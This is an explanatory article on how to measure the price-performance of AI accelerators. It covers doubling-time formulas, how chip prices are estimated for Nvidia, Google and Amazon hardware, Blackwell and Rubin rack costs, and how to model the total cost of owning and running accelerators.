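# Measuring the price-performance of AI hardware: methods and pitfalls

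## What price-performance means and how a doubling time is calculated

Price-performance is the amount of computing that a given sum of money buys, calculated as performance divided by cost. For the chips that train and run AI, researchers usually report its trend as a doubling time, which is the number of years before a dollar buys twice as much computing, assuming steady growth. Published doubling times for these chips range from under two years to more than four.

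A chip's price alone is a poor guide to how much computation a dollar buys. *What you need to know about AI chips*, a primer from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the release price of Nvidia's flagship AI chip as $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100). The H100 cost six times as much but performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar, which implies that it was roughly a hundred times as fast.

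Buyers need to know price-performance to judge whether a new generation of chips justifies its higher price. Forecasters need it to convert a budget into an amount of computation. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train leading language models grows 5 times a year, while the cost of training grows 3.5 times. If both trends describe the same models, each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation every year. National statisticians need it because they measure an economy's real output by dividing spending by a price index, and an index that omits part of the improvement in chips will understate output. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a paper on price indexes for AI services, cites earlier research in which errors of this kind in information technology led directly to errors in measured output.

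### The hardware and its units

An accelerator is a chip built or adapted for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The main examples are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, originally developed to draw images for games), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. According to the primer, Nvidia's chips supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025, a large enough share to dominate most averages.

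The usual unit of speed is the floating-point operation per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. A modern accelerator can perform hundreds of trillions of operations per second, so specification sheets use the teraFLOP/s (TFLOP/s), which is one trillion FLOP/s. The listed figure is the chip's peak speed, which it could reach only if nothing slowed it down.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, which sets how many bits represent each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16, and newer formats use 8 or 4. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed but reduces precision, though AI models often work well enough with less precision. Nvidia increased its chips' speed further in 2017 by adding tensor cores, circuits that carry out many multiplications and additions in one tick of the chip's clock. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter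 GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) report that the first version performed 64 combined multiply-and-add steps per tick.

The two effects together are large. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), an H100 reaches about 990 TFLOP/s in FP16 on its tensor cores and about 1,980 trillion operations per second with 8-bit integers. Those speeds are about 15 and 30 times the same chip's ordinary FP32 speed, which works out at some 66 TFLOP/s. (Some chips can also skip zeros in the data, which gives them a second and higher peak.)

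Accelerators are used both to train models and to run them, which is called inference. The computation needed for training does not depend on how many people later use the model, but every use requires more computation for inference. Chips can rank differently on the two tasks, because inference often depends heavily on how fast a chip reads its memory and exchanges data with neighbouring chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares hardware on these speeds as well as on FLOP/s.

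Few large buyers install bare chips. Nvidia's DGX H100 server holds eight H100 GPUs with fast links between them, and the company's NVL72 racks link 72 GPUs. The technology research firm AIMultiple lists the rack for Rubin, the Nvidia generation that follows Blackwell, at 72 GPUs, 36 conventional processors and 3,600 petaFLOP/s in a 4-bit format, or 50 petaFLOP/s per GPU (a petaFLOP/s is a thousand TFLOP/s). Dividing the speed of all 72 GPUs by the price of the GPUs alone leaves out the cost of the conventional processors, the networking and the cabinet.

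### Choosing the two halves of the ratio

"Performance per dollar" therefore means little without a definition of both performance and cost. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) uses peak FP32 speed and the purchase price in 2024 dollars, excluding electricity, cooling and buildings. Epoch AI's 2026 series also uses the purchase price of the chip or module, but its performance measure takes into account speed in shorter number formats. For another chart of leading Nvidia hardware, Epoch AI divided the price of a whole DGX server by eight. These methods are all reasonable, but they give different results.

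The H100's price-performance depends heavily on the number format. At a price of $30,000, its peak performance per dollar is 66 billion FLOP/s at 8-bit precision, 33 billion at FP16, and 2.2 billion at plain FP32.

The choice of price also affects the result. Epoch AI models the H100's price as $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives Nvidia's later B200, a Blackwell chip, a price of $40,000 and FP16 performance of 2,250 TFLOP/s, or 56 billion FLOP/s per dollar. That is 1.7 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 at its 2023 price, but just under 1.5 times as much at its 2025 price.

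### Speed per dollar and work per dollar

Two similar-looking units cause a good deal of confusion. FLOP/s per dollar is the speed that a dollar of purchase price buys. FLOP per dollar, without the "/s", is the total number of operations that a dollar pays for. To get from one to the other, an analyst needs to know how long the chip will stay in service and how hard it will work:

FLOP per dollar = (peak FLOP/s × share of peak used × seconds in service) ÷ cost

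*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI might affect economic growth, contains a simple price-performance calculation. An H100 that costs $30,000 and performs 10¹⁵ operations per second could perform about 3 × 10²² operations in a year, or roughly 10¹⁸ per dollar per year. This assumes that the chip runs at peak performance all year, which no chip does. Epoch AI's 2023 hardware report says that chips run at 20% to 70% of peak during training.

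Service life is just as uncertain. The 2023 report spread the purchase price over two years. The more recent primer cites a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. At the same FLOP/s per dollar, an H100 delivers about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar if it runs at 20% of peak for two years, and about 2.9 × 10¹⁸, nearly seven times as many, if it runs at 70% of peak for 3.9 years.

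The distinction between FLOP/s per dollar and FLOP per dollar often matters less for trends. Assuming the same lifetime and rate of use for every chip multiplies every figure by the same constant, which leaves the growth rate unchanged. Under that assumption, one can compare, as Epoch AI did in 2022, a measured doubling time of 2.46 years for FLOP/s per dollar with the 2.5 years that the forecaster Ajeya Cotra had assumed for FLOP per dollar. If newer chips last longer or sit idle more than older ones, the two measures grow at different rates.

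Both units can mislead in comparisons between chips if the number format is badly chosen. The best FP32 result in the 2023 report belonged to a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, at 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar over two years, or about 67 billion FLOP/s per dollar. This is about thirty times the H100's FP32 figure. But FP32 leaves out the tensor cores, which account for most of the H100's value for AI, and the report warns that some chips with good individual price-performance lack the connections or the reliability for large clusters. The FP32 result therefore doesn't mean that AI companies should have filled their data centres with gaming cards.

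### From yearly growth to a doubling time

Suppose performance per dollar grows by a fraction g each year. After t years a dollar buys (1 + g)ᵗ times as much as at the start. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time T:

T = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) reports growth that corresponds to a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ ln(1.30) = 0.693 ÷ 0.262, or about 2.6 years. Growth of 41% a year gives 2.0 years, the pace most people associate with Moore's law. Growth of 49%, Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, gives 1.7 years. The annual growth rate for a doubling time of T years is g = 2^(1/T) − 1, so a doubling time of 2.5 years means growth of 32% a year.

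Some publications report growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, where one OOM is a factor of ten. Dividing 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2) by the OOMs per year gives the doubling time. The *Trends in AI* dashboard lists the same trend as growth of 1.49× a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years and 0.17 OOMs a year.

The number of times price-performance doubles in a year is the reciprocal of speed's doubling time in years minus the reciprocal of price's. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the FP16 speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices doubled roughly every 5.03 years. If both rates held for the same set of chips, speed per dollar would double 1/1.43 − 1/5.03 = 0.50 times a year, or once every two years. As long as chip prices are rising, the doubling time for speed alone will always be shorter than the one for price-performance.

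### Price falls and performance gains

Many authors, especially economists, invert the ratio and track the price per unit of performance. The information is the same but the percentages differ. When that price falls by a fraction f, a dollar buys 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as much performance. For example, a 24% fall leaves the price at 0.76 of its old level, so performance per dollar rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.76, or about 31.6%.

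| Yearly rise in performance per dollar | Equivalent yearly fall in price per unit of performance | Doubling time | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23.1% | 2.6 years | 14× |
| 31.6% | 24% | 2.5 years | 16× |
| 41% | 29.1% | 2.0 years | 31× |
| 42.9% | 30% | 1.9 years | 35× |
| 49% | 32.9% | 1.7 years | 54× |
| 69.5% | 41% | 1.3 years | 196× |

A yearly decline in dollars per unit of performance is easy to confuse with a yearly rise in performance per dollar, and confusing them gives the wrong doubling time. Zheng and colleagues fit a 30% yearly decline in dollars per TFLOP/s for FP16, which means price-performance doubles every 1.9 years. Rahman's 30% is a yearly rise in performance per dollar, which means it doubles every 2.6 years. The relative gap widens at faster rates. When Zheng and colleagues measure each GPU's performance in the shortest number format its tensor cores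 support, the yearly decline is 41%, which means a doubling time of 1.3 years. A reader who took it for a 41% rise would get 2.0 years.

A published rate of change can also be misread, because economists often use logarithmic rates, which treat growth as continuous. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) compares a $349 GPU from 2007 that delivered 0.3 TFLOP/s with a $299 GPU from 2024 that delivered 15.1, and gives an average price decline of 24% a year over the 17 years. The price of one TFLOP/s fell from $1,163 to about $20, a factor of 59. The natural logarithm of 59, divided by 17, is 0.24, so the 24% is a logarithmic rate. The ordinary year-on-year fall is 21%, the rise in performance per dollar is 27%, and the doubling time is 2.9 years. Reading the 24% as an ordinary yearly fall would give a doubling time of 2.5 years, and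 reading it as a yearly rise would give 3.2. Where a source prints its starting and ending values, it is better to calculate the doubling time from those and ignore the percentage.

### How small differences compound

A difference of less than a year in the doubling time has a much larger effect on a forecast over ten years than over three or four. Over ten years, a doubling time of 1.7 years multiplies performance per dollar by 2^(10/1.7), or about 59, while a doubling time of 2.6 years multiplies it by about 14. A forecaster with a fixed budget for 2036 would therefore expect to buy about four times as much computing under the first assumption as under the second.

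Rounding the doubling time affects long projections. Growth of 49% a year multiplies price-performance by about 54 over a decade, but the rounded doubling time of 1.7 years gives about 59. Statistical uncertainty matters far more. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% a year, which gives a ten-year factor of between about 22 and 160.

The formula also assumes steady growth, but the growth behind the 49% figure was uneven. Epoch AI found that price-performance rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. An analyst whose data ended in mid-2024 would have calculated a doubling time of about twelve years.

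## Finding the price of a chip that has no list price

The H100 has no official price, so Epoch AI uses estimates. Most published prices for other data-centre accelerators are also estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data, the last flagship Nvidia AI product with a recommended retail price may have been the DGX A100, an eight-GPU server that launched in 2020 at $199,000.

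### Why sellers seldom publish a price

Large buyers negotiate lower prices. Microsoft reportedly pays about $10,000 for AMD's MI300X, the bottom of the $10,000 to $15,000 range that Epoch AI uses for that chip. The Chinese designer Cambricon probably gave ByteDance, its dominant customer in 2024, a steep discount on the Siyuan 590. A year later, Cambricon had more large customers and less foreign competition, and the chip's average price was 26% higher in yuan.

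Some discounts don't appear on the invoice. In *TPUv7*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) argue that Nvidia would rather invest in the AI companies that buy its chips than cut its prices. They estimate that OpenAI has saved about 30% on its Nvidia hardware because it could threaten to buy TPUs, but a record of what OpenAI paid per GPU could miss that saving entirely.

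Bundling also hides the price of a chip. A Rubin rack from NVIDIA contains GPUs, CPUs, network cards, data-processing units and switches, and the buyer pays for the whole rack. Until recently, Google and Amazon did not sell their accelerators. They used the chips themselves or rented them out, so the only price to find was the procurement cost, which is what each company paid its manufacturing partners.

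### Ways to estimate a price

A report of an actual sale is the most direct evidence. For the H20, a slower version of the H100 that Nvidia built to satisfy US export rules on China, Reuters reported $12,000 to $15,000 per card in early 2024, and a trade site reported $12,000 that July. Reports on the H100 agree much less. In March 2024, CNBC cited analysts' estimates of $25,000 to $40,000 without separating the price of the GPU itself from its share of the server's price. Six months later, SemiAnalysis put Nvidia's price at $20,000 to $23,000, after a recent price cut.

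Executives' statements carry more authority, but their figures tend to be rounded. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that Hopper revenue was about $126 billion, which suggests an average price closer to $30,000.

The ambiguity of the word "GPU" causes a larger error. Huang also spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he was counting dies, the separate pieces of silicon, and each Blackwell package holds two. Dividing revenue by his figure would halve the estimated price per package. Nvidia has also switched between counting dies and packages in its product names. Lockwood records that the company said in 2025 it would call the Rubin rack NVL144, after the number of dies, and in 2026 went back to NVL72, after the number of packages.

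An analyst can also divide the value of an order by the number of units. Analysts' figures of about 1 million H20s and $12 billion in revenue for 2024 give about $12,000 per chip, which fits the reported sales. This works only if both numbers cover the same goods. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services* announces up to one million TPUs and spending of "tens of billions of dollars", but the money also pays for cloud services. Unit counts can also be badly wrong. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 shipments from 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a figure. For the same spending, the lower count would raise the price per chip by a factor of 1.8.

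Reseller listings are easy to collect, but their prices tend to be high. In a small set of public listings that Epoch AI gathered, H100 servers cost about $35,000 per GPU, with no clear trend over time. Large buyers were reportedly paying in the low to mid $20,000s by 2024 and 2025. A price series built on listings would overstate the H100's price and miss its decline.

When only a server price is available, the analyst has to subtract the cost of everything that isn't an accelerator. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that an eight-GPU H100 server cost about $270,000, of which the GPUs made up $195,000. That is about $34,000 per GPU with the rest of the server included and $24,000 without it. Del Sozzo and colleagues, who could not find prices for about a third of the GPUs they studied, approximated the price of Nvidia's B300 from its server version. Subtracting too little inflates the estimate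 of the chip's price, and the error probably grows with each generation because newer racks contain more networking equipment.

The last resort is a bill of materials, an itemised estimate of what the chip costs to make, to which the analyst adds the seller's margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to produce. A gross margin of 75% implies a price of $25,600, and a margin of 80% implies $32,000, which is 25% higher. An outsider can hardly verify a five-point difference in margin for a single product. Epoch AI considers price estimates based on production cost and margin less credible than financial reporting for Nvidia, but little other evidence is available for TPUs.

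Epoch AI estimates what Google pays for a TPU by adding up the costs of the processor die, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the packaging that joins them, and smaller items such as the circuit board and testing. It then applies the margin of Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, and estimates that margin at 50% to 65%. For the TPU v6e, production costs of $1,600 to $1,900 give an estimated price of $3,400 to $5,000, with a median of $4,100. The median for the newer v7 is $12,000. Two outside estimates for the v7 are similar, at $12,000 and $13,000, but a third is only $8,000.

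### Epoch AI's price method

For its 2026 price-performance series, Epoch AI gives each chip one representative purchase price, which is what buyers were paying around the time the chip began shipping in volume. The price covers the accelerator card or module but not the rest of the server. Epoch AI draws on reported transactions, executives' statements and order values for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, and uses procurement cost for Google and Amazon chips.

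When the evidence gives only a price range, Epoch AI takes the geometric mean, which is the square root of the low price times the high one. Its range for the GB200, the version of the B200 that goes into 72-GPU racks, is $33,000 to $42,000, so the geometric mean is about $37,200, close to the ordinary average of $37,500. The geometric mean has the advantage of giving the same answer whether one averages dollars per unit of performance or performance per dollar.

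Epoch AI uses a single price for each chip except the H100, whose price it varies by year. It groups the H100 with the H200, which has more memory, and prices them at $30,000 per chip in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. These prices are close to the geometric means of its yearly ranges, which run from $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023 and from $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025. Epoch AI had already raised the ranges somewhat to account for server revenue and Huang's sales figures.

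Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's unit sales by dividing revenue by price, so if the price is too high, the estimated number of chips is too low, and vice versa. In January 2026, according to its changelog, it fixed a bug that had made its Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended. The lower prices pushed estimated H100 and H200 shipments above the number Nvidia had disclosed, and Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions to bring the estimate back down. Its Hopper prices are therefore partly chosen to match the round shipment figures given by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and are not independent of the shipments they are used to estimate.

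The price ranges make comparisons of performance per dollar uncertain. On Epoch AI's performance measure, a GB200 GPU is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At the central prices for 2025, it delivers 1.76 times as much performance per dollar. That ratio rises to 2.3 with the lowest GB200 price and the highest H100 price, and falls to 1.3 with the highest GB200 price and the lowest H100 price.

### What Blackwell and Rubin cost

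Most estimates for newer hardware start from the price of a whole rack. The bank HSBC put a GB200 rack at $2.6 million, while SemiAnalysis estimated $3.2 million to $3.5 million. For the GB300, an upgrade with more memory, HSBC estimated $3 million, and Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* cites an industry source who put GB300 racks at $6 million to $6.5 million and Rubin racks at $5 million to $7 million, though its headline gives a top figure of $8.8 million. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485 percent* cites Morgan Stanley's estimates of $7.8 million for a Rubin rack and about $4 million for a GB300 rack. The highest figure, $9.1 million, comes from the investment bank Bernstein, as reported in Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. Bernstein expects memory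 prices to rise further.

| Generation | GPU alone | Rack of 72 GPUs | Rack price ÷ 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | $2.6–3.5 million | $36,000–49,000 |
| GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | $3.0–6.5 million | $42,000–90,000 |
| Rubin | $55,000 | $5.0–9.1 million | $69,000–126,000 |

Quotes vary partly because they include different things. The source for the $5 million to $7 million range said that those Rubin racks include about $1 million of storage, and that many quoted figures are the assembler's price without a proper warranty. Tom's Hardware describes the $7.8 million estimate as the cost to large cloud companies, whereas Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, describes it as a bill of materials. The estimate counts the GPUs at Nvidia's selling price, so it includes Nvidia's margin, but if Mujtaba is right, the server maker's margin would be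 extra.

The $55,000 figure for a single Rubin GPU may be too low. In Mujtaba's breakdown, the GPUs, the conventional processors and about $2 million of memory cost $6.14 million in total. The memory line appears to include high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits inside the GPU package. If so, a complete Rubin GPU costs more than $55,000, and it would cost about $83,000 if the whole $2 million belonged to the GPUs.

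Comparisons between generations depend on whether an analyst uses the price of the rack or of the GPU. By Morgan Stanley's figures, the rack's price rose by a factor of 1.95 from GB300 to Rubin, but the GPU component's price rose by a factor of only 1.57. Whatever the gain in speed, an analyst who uses the rack price will find about a fifth less improvement per dollar than one who uses the GPU price. Using the rack price for one generation and the GPU price for the other is more misleading still. A GB300 rack at $4 million works out at about $55,600 per GPU, so anyone who compared that with $55,000 for a bare Rubin GPU would conclude that the price had not risen.

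### Procurement cost against market price

In Epoch AI's data for the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100. The TPU's peak speed is about 93% of the H100's, so its advantage comes from its price, $4,100 against $26,000. The H100's price includes Nvidia's margin, while the TPU's includes Broadcom's margin but not Google's. Epoch AI acknowledges that this makes TPUs and Trainium look like better value than they would at the price an outside buyer would probably pay.

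Adding an assumed margin for Google gives an idea of how much:

| Google's assumed gross margin | Price of a TPU v6e | Performance per dollar, H100 = 1 | Performance per dollar, GB200 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (procurement cost) | $4,100 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| 30% | $5,900 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| 50% | $8,200 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 75% | $16,400 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The 75% in the bottom row is roughly Nvidia's own gross margin, and at that level the TPU has worse price-performance than Blackwell. Applying that margin to the TPU is a severe assumption, because Broadcom has already taken its share of the profit. Another approach is to compare production costs, which exclude the sellers' margins. The B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's speed and costs about $6,400 to make, while the TPU v6e costs about $1,750. The TPU then delivers about 1.5 times Blackwell's performance per dollar, so most of its apparent advantage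 comes from differences in sellers' margins.

Sales to outside customers now make a check possible, though for the v7 and not the v6e. Patel and colleagues report that Anthropic is buying 400,000 v7 chips from Broadcom in finished racks for about $10 billion. That is $25,000 per chip, roughly twice Epoch AI's procurement cost of $12,000, but it includes the rest of the rack. One estimate for the H100 put the price of a complete server 38% above that of its GPUs. If TPU racks carry a similar premium, the chip itself accounts for about $18,000, of which about 34% is margin over procurement cost. Applying the same margin to the v6e would lower its ratio from 5.9 to about 3.9.

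Comparing the prices of finished racks avoids having to guess the rack premium. At Epoch AI's chip prices, the TPU v7 delivers about 2.8 times as much performance per dollar as the GB200. At finished-rack prices of $25,000 per TPU and $36,000 to $49,000 per GB200 GPU, it delivers only 1.3 to 1.8 times as much. Anthropic is an unusually large customer and may well pay less than others would.

There is little further evidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic places $21 billion order for Google chips via Broadcom* gives a confirmed total but not the number of chips. At $25,000 each, $21 billion would buy 840,000. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud CEO*, quotes Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, as saying that Google's TPUs pay for themselves in half the time GPUs take. If customers paid the same for a given amount of computing on either, that would suggest TPUs have about twice the price-performance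 of GPUs at Google's costs, but TPU customers may be paying less.

More sales will not necessarily reveal a chip price. Google's TPU hardware business was only beginning in July, according to Ghoshal (2026) in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*. By October, Kurian was describing the product as a complete system that included software and optical networking, as Haranas (2026) reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. Epoch AI has committed in *AI Chip Sales* to using the average price paid by all TPU customers once outside sales enter its data. This is sensible, but it will make TPUs look more expensive in the series without any change in the hardware. The effect could be large, since Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

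### Price changes, restricted chips and missing chips

A chip's price-performance can improve after launch even if the chip doesn't change. In Epoch AI's data, the H100's performance per dollar rises by 25% between early 2023 and late 2025. The fall in price from $30,000 to $26,000 accounts for a 15% gain, and general inflation accounts for the rest, because the series uses constant 2025 dollars. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, with data from January 2026, uses a price of $25,000 for the H100 in every quarter, so it doesn't show the fall in price. The 2026 series also holds every other chip's price constant, so it omits any discounts on the GB200 after the GB300 arrived.

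Export rules also distort prices. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's peak speed but sold for nearly half the price, so its performance per dollar was 32% of the H100's. Chinese buyers accepted this because they could not legally buy the better chip. An average should include the H20 if it is meant to measure what buyers got, but not if it is meant to measure what the technology could deliver. In the first quarter of 2025, the H20 accounted for about a tenth of the spending that Epoch AI tracks, and leaving it out would raise that quarter's average performance per dollar by about 9%.

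The 2026 series covers 24 accelerators and omits Amazon's first Trainium and its Inferentia chips because no price is available for them. It also omits Microsoft's Maia, Meta's MTIA, Intel's Gaudi and the products of Groq and Cerebras, whose sales Epoch AI does not track. Leaving out the Amazon chips barely affects an average weighted by spending, because they account for less than half a percent of the computing capacity tracked. Missing prices matter more in a study that counts every chip model equally. Such a study mainly loses chips that companies built for themselves and keeps those with a public price, which favours gaming cards over the hardware in large data centres.

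## Working out the total cost of owning and running an accelerator

The price of a chip is less than half of what its owner spends on it. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), AI chips account for an average of 44% of the hardware and energy cost of a training run. The rest of the server accounts for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for 9%. These shares exclude the costs of the building and staff. Total cost of ownership (TCO) adds these, and dividing the total by the hours in which the hardware does useful work gives a cost per accelerator-hour.

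### The inputs

Most of the money goes on one-off purchases: the accelerator, its share of the rest of the server, networking, storage, and the building with its power supply and cooling plant. An owner who keeps the hardware in someone else's data centre (colocation) pays yearly rent for the building instead. The other yearly costs are electricity, staff and repairs.

To calculate an electricity bill from a chip's power draw, an analyst multiplies the draw by the cooling overhead, which is the power entering the building divided by the power reaching the computers. In an early article on GPU clouds, SemiAnalysis put this ratio at about 1.25 for the clouds' newest facilities and 1.4 or more for most colocation sites.

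The cost of capital is the average of the interest rate on the owner's loans and the return that investors expect, weighted by the amounts borrowed and invested. A company that pays cash still bears this cost, because it could have invested the money elsewhere. The analyst also has to assume a service life and a resale value for the accelerator.

The last input is the number of productive hours, which excludes time lost to failures, restarts and lack of demand. The accelerator's speed during those hours belongs in the performance half of the ratio. An analyst who also reduces the hours because the chip runs below peak speed counts the same loss twice.

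### The formula and a worked example

TCO per productive hour = (purchase cost × annuity factor + yearly running costs) ÷ productive hours per year

The annuity factor converts a purchase into equal yearly payments that repay the cost with interest. For a cost of capital r and a service life of n years:

annuity factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

At 10% over five years, the factor is 0.264, so a $50,000 purchase costs $13,190 a year. On average, $10,000 of that repays the price and $3,190 covers financing. To allow for resale, the analyst subtracts the resale value, divided by (1 + r)ⁿ, from the purchase cost before applying the factor.

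As an illustration, suppose an accelerator costs $50,000, including its share of the server, network, storage and building, and the cost of capital is 10%. The accelerator and its share of the other equipment draw 2 kW, cooling multiplies that by 1.2, and electricity costs $0.08 per kWh. Electricity then costs 2 × 1.2 × $0.08, or about $0.19 an hour.

| Service life | Purchase cost per hour | With electricity | With electricity, at 70% productive use |
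|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $1.80 | $1.99 | $2.85 |
| 5 years | $1.51 | $1.70 | $2.43 |
| 6 years | $1.31 | $1.50 | $2.15 |

The last column assumes that an idle accelerator draws as much power as a busy one. If it drew none, the five-year figure would be $2.34 instead of $2.43.

The example leaves out staff, repairs and resale. Staff and repairs add about $0.06 per hour owned for every 1% of the purchase cost spent on them each year. Selling the hardware for $10,000 after five years lowers the cost by about $0.19 per hour, as much as the electricity adds. The example also writes off the building as quickly as the chip, which overstates the building's cost. If $10,000 of the $50,000 pays for a building that lasts 20 years, the five-year cost falls by $0.17 per hour.

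### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the five-year cost at 70% productive use, $2.43, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Illustrative range | Cost per productive hour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive use | 90% to 50% | $1.89–3.40 | $1.51 |
| Purchase cost | $40,000 to $60,000 | $2.00–2.86 | $0.86 |
| Service life | 6 to 4 years | $2.15–2.85 | $0.70 |
| Cost of capital | 5.9% to 13% | $2.20–2.59 | $0.39 |
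| Staff and repairs, per year | 0% to 4% of purchase cost | $2.43–2.75 | $0.33 |
| Resale value | $10,000 to nothing | $2.16–2.43 | $0.27 |
| Electricity price per kWh | $0.04 to $0.12 | $2.29–2.56 | $0.27 |
| Cooling overhead | 1.1 to 1.4 | $2.40–2.47 | $0.07 |

Which input affects the result most depends on the range assumed for each. For new hardware, it can easily be the purchase cost. Quotes for a GB300 rack work out to between $42,000 and $90,000 per GPU, which would move the result from $2.08 to $4.15.

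Assumptions about productive use and service life matter much less in a comparison between two chips, provided the analyst uses the same ones for both, because changing them scales both costs by nearly the same factor. Using different assumptions can distort the comparison. At a 10% cost of capital, assuming a four-year life for a new chip and a six-year life for an old one makes the new chip's purchase cost per hour 37% higher than the old one's if the two chips have the same price.

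Electricity costs much less than the hardware. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) puts the capital cost of GB300 systems at $37.40 per watt. Spread over four years at 10%, that is $11.80 per watt each year, compared with $0.84 for electricity at the price and cooling overhead in the example. Electricity's share of the total has probably been shrinking. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the power consumption of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled about every 15 years, while their release prices doubled about every five.

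An owner who cannot get more power can do more work in total with a chip that produces more per megawatt. A total cost of ownership (TCO) based on the market price of electricity does not include the value of that extra work.

### How failures reduce productive hours

Large training runs are especially vulnerable to failures because one faulty machine can stop thousands of accelerators. Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026), in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, give formulas for the time lost. A training run saves its progress at intervals in checkpoints, and after a failure it restarts from the last one. The time lost to each failure is the sum of the time needed to notice it, the time since the last checkpoint (on average, half the interval between checkpoints), and the time needed to restart. If no spare machine is ready, the run also has to wait for a repair.

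Suppose it takes five minutes to notice a failure and 15 to restart, and that the run saves a checkpoint every hour. Each failure then loses 50 minutes on average, including 30 minutes of work done since the last checkpoint. A cluster that fails every 4.8 hours would lose 17% of its time. Saving a checkpoint every 20 minutes would reduce the loss to 10%, ignoring the time that saving takes.

SemiAnalysis's online calculator shows three sample clusters. Two fail every 4.8 hours and lose about 14% of their useful output, which raises the cost per productive hour by 16%. The third fails every 2.9 hours and loses 28%, which raises the cost by 40%.

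Nanos and colleagues estimate that, at the same price per GPU-hour, large training workloads cost 5% to 15% less in total on a top-rated GPU cloud than on one rated a tier lower. For inference on single servers, the difference is close to zero because other servers can take over a failed one's requests. One reason for caution about the training figure is that the cloud company Nebius says in *Calculating the Total Cost of a GPU Cluster* that it commissioned SemiAnalysis to model pre-training, research and inference workloads, and that Nebius was the cheapest provider for all of them.

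### Published estimates and different kinds of owner

The best-known commercial model is SemiAnalysis' *AI Cloud TCO Model*, which adds up server, networking, colocation, power and financing costs for each accelerator and type of buyer. Subscribers can change its assumptions about the mix of debt and equity, the depreciation period, repairs and tax. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) uses the model to estimate costs for three groups: hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and leading AI labs that own their chips, large "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs), and customers who rent on three-year contracts. The estimates for both groups of owners assume a four-year life.

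SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* lists the July 2026 estimates for hyperscalers:

| Accelerator | TCO per hour | H100 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | $0.95 | 0.81 |
| Google TPU v7 | $1.03 | 0.88 |
| Nvidia H100 | $1.17 | 1.00 |
| AMD MI355X | $1.50 | 1.28 |
| Nvidia B200 | $1.73 | 1.48 |
| Nvidia GB200 | $1.86 | 1.59 |
| Nvidia GB300 | $2.31 | 1.97 |
| Nvidia VR200 (Rubin) | $3.61 | 3.09 |

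The annuity formula gives a rough check on these numbers. Chen and colleagues say that colocation rent and electricity usually make up less than 20% of TCO. If 80% of the GB300's TCO is capital spending spread over four years, the implied purchase cost per GPU is about $51,000 at a 10% cost of capital and $56,000 at 5.9%. A $4 million GB300 rack costs $55,600 per GPU, which is within this range, so the estimate is plausible.

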